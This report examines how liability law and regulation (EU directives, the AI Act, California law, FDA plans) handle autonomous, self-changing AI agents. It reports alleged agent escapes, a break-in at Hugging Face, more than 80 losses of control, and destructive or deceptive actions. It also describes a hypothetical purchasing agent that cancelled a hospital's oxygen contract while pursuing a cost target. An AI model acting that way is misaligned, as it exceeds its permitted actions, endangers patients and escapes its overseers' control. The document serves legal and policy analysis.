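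The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or online, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias concluded almost the reverse, that such unpredictability excuses the maker.

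The agent's notes would probably count as learning, even though its weights never changed, because the directive's wording doesn't depend on where a product stores what it has learned. The software company would also struggle to argue that the defect arose after the sale, because that defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Under the preamble, a product counts as newly placed on the market when an update or its own learning substantially changes it. A purchasing agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

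Foresight still matters in one defence. In most circumstances, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. Researchers have published so many examples of agents pursuing a goal at the expense of its purpose that this defence would probably fail here.

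The directive has large gaps for a case like this one. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Some professional property and data are excluded. The patient could sue the software company, and perhaps the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the price of a new oxygen contract.

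The patient would still have to show that the cancellation caused the injury. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, if a company refuses, presume that its product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

### California rules out one excuse

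California has addressed the responsibility gap with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The law applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new ground for liability. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame other people. In the hospital case, the hospital and the software company could still blame each other, though neither could blame the agent.

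The law bars the company from arguing that "the agent did it on its own", but the company can still make the similar argument that "nobody could have foreseen that a purchasing agent would cancel the oxygen". How much the law achieves depends on how specifically a defendant must have been able to foresee the harm. In negligence law, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it came about was not. By that standard the argument would rarely succeed, because wrongly cancelling something important is the most obvious danger of an agent that cancels things.

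An early test came on 29 September 2026, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit relies on section 1714.46 and California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Bot Mutiny reports.

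The computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission. Even if OpenAI can't blame its agents' autonomy, the nonprofit still has to show that the company had the required knowledge, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not the nonprofit's.

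### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California itself sued OpenAI in San Francisco under older and broader laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and of creating a public nuisance, which means endangering the community at large.

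In its complaint, the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks, yet removed safeguards for testing, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. This is a legal version of the reply about choosing to deploy. OpenAI may have been unable to predict which company its agents would attack, but the state says it knew enough to expect an attack of some kind. At a press conference, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

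The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such a history makes another loss of control much easier to foresee, but it matters when the 80 cases happened and when OpenAI learned of them. Cases that came to light after July are weak evidence of what the company should have expected before then. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, also points out that the state's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. OpenAI has publicly reported 27.

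The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected the problem.

The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests and monitors its models. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation,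 and ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users worldwide.

The case was still pending in late November, and none of the allegations had been proven. It may end without a clear ruling on foreseeability. The parties could settle, or the state could win on its claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which depends on what the company said rather than on what its agents were likely to do. The nuisance claim is more likely to depend on what OpenAI knew. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint for use in homes.

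### Who answers for the oxygen contract?

The hospital would most probably be liable to the patient. It owes its patients reasonable care, and it can't avoid that duty by delegating purchasing to software any more than by delegating it to a contractor. The hospital was careless to let an agent cancel any contract without first marking the ones that patients' lives depended on, even if nobody could have predicted this cancellation.

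| Who | Ground for holding them responsible | Their best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Negligence towards the patient | The main supplier caused the shortage |
| Software company | A defective product in the EU; negligence or a defective product in California | The hospital used the agent for contracts it wasn't meant to handle |
| Model's developer | A defective component, if the model itself was unsafe | The fault lay in the notes and permissions that others added |
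| Finance director | Moral responsibility for the goal and the agent's access | The company never explained how the agent learned |
| Clerk | Approved the list | Had no realistic chance of noticing the problem |

Small changes in the facts would shift the responsibility. If the company had warned customers not to use the agent for medical supplies, the hospital's share would grow. If the hospital had excluded those supplies and an update had silently removed the exclusion, most of the responsibility would move to the company. If the agent had found a way round the exclusion by itself, the company might argue that it could not have foreseen this, though that argument is less plausible now than it was before the summer of 2026.

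The director deserves more moral blame than the clerk, though the clerk is more likely to face discipline. The director set a target without saying what the agent had to protect, and was senior enough to know that a hospital buys some things it hopes never to use. Neither would usually pay damages, because employers normally pay for the mistakes their staff make at work.

The hospital could then try to recover its costs from the software company, mainly under their contract, but software contracts often cap what the seller owes. The hospital would also need evidence of why the agent cancelled the oxygen. If the agent had since rewritten its notes and nobody had kept the old version, the hospital might be unable to show that the agent had learned to treat unused contracts as waste.

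## What do laws and standards require of systems that act and change by themselves?

Liability law decides who pays after something like the cancelled oxygen contract. Other rules set requirements that developers must meet before anyone uses a system. These rules address autonomy mostly by requiring human oversight. Adaptation is harder to regulate because an approval covers one version of a system, which may have changed since.

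### Which systems the EU's oversight rule covers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others are systems that their providers intend for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

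Neither test depends on how autonomous the system is. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if a manager reads every ranking. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. The agent that repairs invoices could work unsupervised without falling under the rule. The hospital's purchasing agent would probably fall outside it too, since buying supplies is not a listed use.

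The oversight rule doesn't apply to anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the EU postponed the rule because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

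A company that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Companies must therefore work out for themselves what effective oversight means, with some help from national guidance, such as that from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

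### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

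Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

These demands are easier to picture for a program that gives advice than for an agent. Suppose a recruiting agent screens applicants overnight and e-mails rejections to most of them. A manager can't disregard those rejections as she could a ranking, because the e-mails have already gone out. To make reversal possible, the provider would have to delay the e-mails or give rejected applicants a way to be reconsidered. Stopping an agent also needs thought, because one that halts halfway through updating a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

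Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous agent is still legal but needs stronger measures. A person does not have to approve every action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

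### Guidance for agents in Singapore and the United States

Singapore released its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir describe it as apparently the only formal framework that deals specifically with agentic AI. Organisations that follow it assess an agent's risks in advance, limit its tools and access accordingly, and name the people accountable for it. They also test the agent before release, monitor it afterwards, and tell users what it can do and what they remain responsible for. People approve actions at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible step, and the organisation checks that this oversight still works.

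The Singaporean framework starts from what an agent can do, whereas the EU starts from the purpose its provider states. The framework would therefore suit both the invoice agent and the purchasing agent. A hospital that followed it would probably have required separate approval for cancelling a medical contract, but the framework is advisory, so no one could have penalised the hospital for ignoring it.

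In the United States, the standards institute NIST also relies on voluntary guidance. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, it recommends that organisations test and evaluate systems throughout their lives. Osmond and Jego object that such testing compares a fixed output with a known answer, while an agent may take a different route to its goal each time. Better tests could partly meet this objection. An evaluator can run the agent many times and check both the final result and any side effects, though this will still miss routes that the agent takes only rarely.

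In 2026 NIST also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, shared protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Reliable identification would let a supplier check whose agent had sent a cancellation and whether that agent had permission. Developers do not have to adopt the resulting standards or protocols, but customers could require them in contracts, and courts might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

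### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate, though small changes could get a quicker review.

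The invoice agent might get a certificate for level 4, where the user acts as approver, if tests confirmed that it always waits for approval before updating the live product. Removing the approval step would move it to level 5 and require a new certificate. Users would have no new duties, but they would know when to expect a request. Developers could also use certificates to choose agents that work well together. In a team of only level 1 agents, each would wait for somebody to assign it work, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

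A certificate of this kind limits an agent's independence but not the damage it can do. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none. The renewal rule clearly covers a new tool, but it does not clearly cover notes that an agent writes for itself. This gap matters because the purchasing agent learned to cancel unused contracts without any change to its tools or instructions.

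### Loosening supervision in stages

Regulators can also let autonomy grow as evidence builds up. For example, a regulator could let an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams. For the first 100 patients, a physician would approve every prescription. For the next 400, a physician would review the decisions afterwards, and from then on would check only a weekly sample.

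On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the AI would move from level 5, where it needs approval, to level 7, where it acts and then reports. The number of cases reviewed without a serious error gives a rough check on whether the evidence justifies each step. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. Those limits would be too high for chemotherapy but may be acceptable for acne creams, as long as the physicians notice any errors.

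The sampling in the final stage is good at revealing common faults but poor at revealing rare ones. If the AI starts making mistakes in 1% of cases and a physician checks 20 cases a week, the chance that a week's sample includes at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. On average, the physician would take more than five weeks to see one.

If the developer replaced the model after the 300th patient, a cautious regulator would restart the count unless the developer could show that the change did not affect prescribing decisions.

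### When does a changed system count as a new one?

Providers of high-risk systems must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks a system against the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, most providers in Annex III areas do this themselves. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body is sometimes required.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explores which changes qualify, using the example of a retailer that buys a program for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The table lists some changes the retailer or its vendor might make and whether each would probably count as a substantial modification.

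| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the program to judge staff for promotion, adding performance reviews and video analysis | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate it |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear, because recruitment remains the purpose but the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Probably not, if the vendor planned for this and the results stay within the assessed limits |
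| The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the first assessment covered such a replacement |

Anyone who substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified version. A personnel department that adds video analysis to a system could therefore take on the duties of a software manufacturer, probably without realising it.

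A broad first assessment requires more testing at the start but leaves room for later changes. A narrow one costs the vendor less but makes it more likely that customers will have to do their own assessment. When an assessment has to be repeated, manufacturers don't have to redo tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's general guide to product rules.

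Giving a system more autonomy can itself be a substantial modification. Schnurr lists new external tools, revised instructions and added agent software among the changes that may affect compliance. If the applicant-ranking program gained the ability to send rejections by itself, its original oversight measures might no longer be enough, even if its model and purpose stayed the same.

Providers also try out new versions on some users before a full release. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate legal route for such tests, which the 2026 regulation extends to AI in regulated products. Schnurr finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models, although their developers routinely test this way.

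### Changes approved in advance

Under Article 43, a high-risk system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption exists because no high-risk system could learn continuously if every change required a new assessment. The explanation of the 2026 amendments to Article 43 mentions no change to the exemption. The Act's Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could cover changes to an agent's notes as well as to its weights.

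Schnurr notes that the exemption covers only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. "The agent will learn from experience" is therefore too vague, because it doesn't specify any particular change. An example of a testable limit is "the agent may reorder its list of suppliers but may not cancel a contract."

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the same idea in more detail for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an approved device. Since December 2022, a federal law has explicitly allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Changes that follow the plan then need no further review. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts:

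- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, all of which must keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what results count as a pass.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

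An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one supporting study, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists took pictures with its help, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the pictures. A change plan can specify a similar test for later versions.

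Suppose a plan for similar software allows retraining on pictures from a newer probe and requires at least 90% of test pictures to be usable. That threshold means little without a sample size. If 90 of 100 pictures are usable, the true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. If 900 of 1,000 are usable, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The plan should also limit how often the manufacturer can try to pass the test. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A system that retrains itself every night would make 20 attempts in less than three weeks, so it needs fresh test cases and a stricter pass mark than a system that changes once a year.

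The European and American arrangements differ most in who checks the plan for future changes. The FDA reviews it before the device reaches patients. For most Annex III uses in the EU, the provider sets the limits, judges whether they are safe and later decides whether a change stayed within them. Authorities can inspect the documents afterwards, but they may not notice that a provider has set its limits too broadly until something goes wrong.

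### Systems that learn from their own results

Article 15 of the AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The lender whose predictions pushed borrowers into default is a good test of this rule, because assessing individuals' creditworthiness is an Annex III use. Its lawyers could argue that the rule doesn't apply because the lender retrains its model once a year and releases a new version, so the system doesn't "continue to learn" in use. They could also argue that its predictions aren't biased, since they match actual defaults more closely every year.

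The second argument takes too narrow a view of bias, because the lender's own charges helped make the predictions come true. But the Act does not define a biased output for this purpose, and a regulator who looked only at accuracy would see nothing wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, and the lender's loop causes no visible disruption. A useful standard would require developers to measure a system's influence on its own data. The lender could do this with a randomised comparison of borrowers.

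### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to use and by shifting blame to the person in charge of oversight. The experiments with planted errors and dangerous commands, in which most reviewers noticed nothing, support Green's first point.

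The AI Act's defenders can reply that it requires more than a person's presence. Oversight must be effective, and it is meant for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management. The draft guidelines also address part of Green's second point, because under them a company can't avoid those other requirements by adding a human reviewer.

The Act's treatment of automation bias is less convincing. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider has to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but people who know about a bias may still have it, so a provider could put a warning on every screen without reducing the bias.

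Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before using it and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification and the evidence. Regulators could apply the same idea to Article 14 without new legislation by asking providers to plant known errors and report what share the reviewers catch. A provider whose reviewers caught 14%, for example, would need another safeguard.

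### Do the definitions fit agents?

Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act depends too heavily on a fixed "intended purpose". An agent works out its own steps, so its developer can't specify them all in advance. The usual reply is that the Act's broad terms already cover agents. *EU AI Act FAQ*, a third-party summary, quotes official guidance that the Act's definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". A purpose also doesn't have to list every step. A recruitment agent, for example, has the same purpose whichever websites it visits.

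This reply works for specialised agents but not for general assistants. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to "get the vacancy filled", and it ranks the applicants without being told to. Nobody sold or configured it for recruitment. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines classify a system by the purpose its provider intended, so a system intended only for other uses isn't high-risk. A company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider, but Schnurr considers that rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour.

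Schnurr also warns against the opposite mistake of treating every company whose staff use a chatbot to summarise CVs as the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr's publisher, the think tank CERRE, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading. Still, the concern is reasonable. A workable test might be whether the agent's output affects who gets the job, even if nobody planned for it to.

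Osmond and Jego also criticise definitions that describe agents as learning. Because most agents have fixed weights and only reread stored text, Osmond and Jego fear that regulators will demand new certification for a system that "has not changed at all". They are right about the weights, but the purchasing agent's behaviour changed without any change to its weights. Their advice to inspect what developers store, retrieve and permit is therefore sound.

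### Agents assembled from several firms' parts

Osmond and Jego further object that the Act's division between provider and deployer breaks down when one company puts another's model into an agent and connects it to a live database. The Act addresses this better than they acknowledge. A company that uses a general-purpose model to build a recruiting tool becomes the tool's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, even if it didn't train the model. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission would also classify several connected systems as one if each one's output influences decisions, which would stop a company from escaping the rules by splitting a recruiting agent into harmless-looking parts.

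Treating the parts as one system settles how it is classified, but not who must act when a part changes. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The vendor of the risk system then improves its estimates for elderly patients, following a plan approved in advance. Nobody has changed the alarm system, but it now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with.

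Suppose the alarm system monitors patients more closely if their estimated risk is above 10%. An elderly patient who used to score 12% now scores 8%, which is more accurate. But the vendor may have chosen the 10% threshold because it worked well with the old, inflated scores. The system now monitors this patient less closely, so an improvement in one product has made the combination less safe.

The Act partly addresses this. Article 25 requires component suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. But the first vendor may have no contract with the alarm system's vendor and may not know that the hospital has connected their systems. The hospital does know, so it is best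 placed to require notice of every update and to test the whole chain before accepting one.
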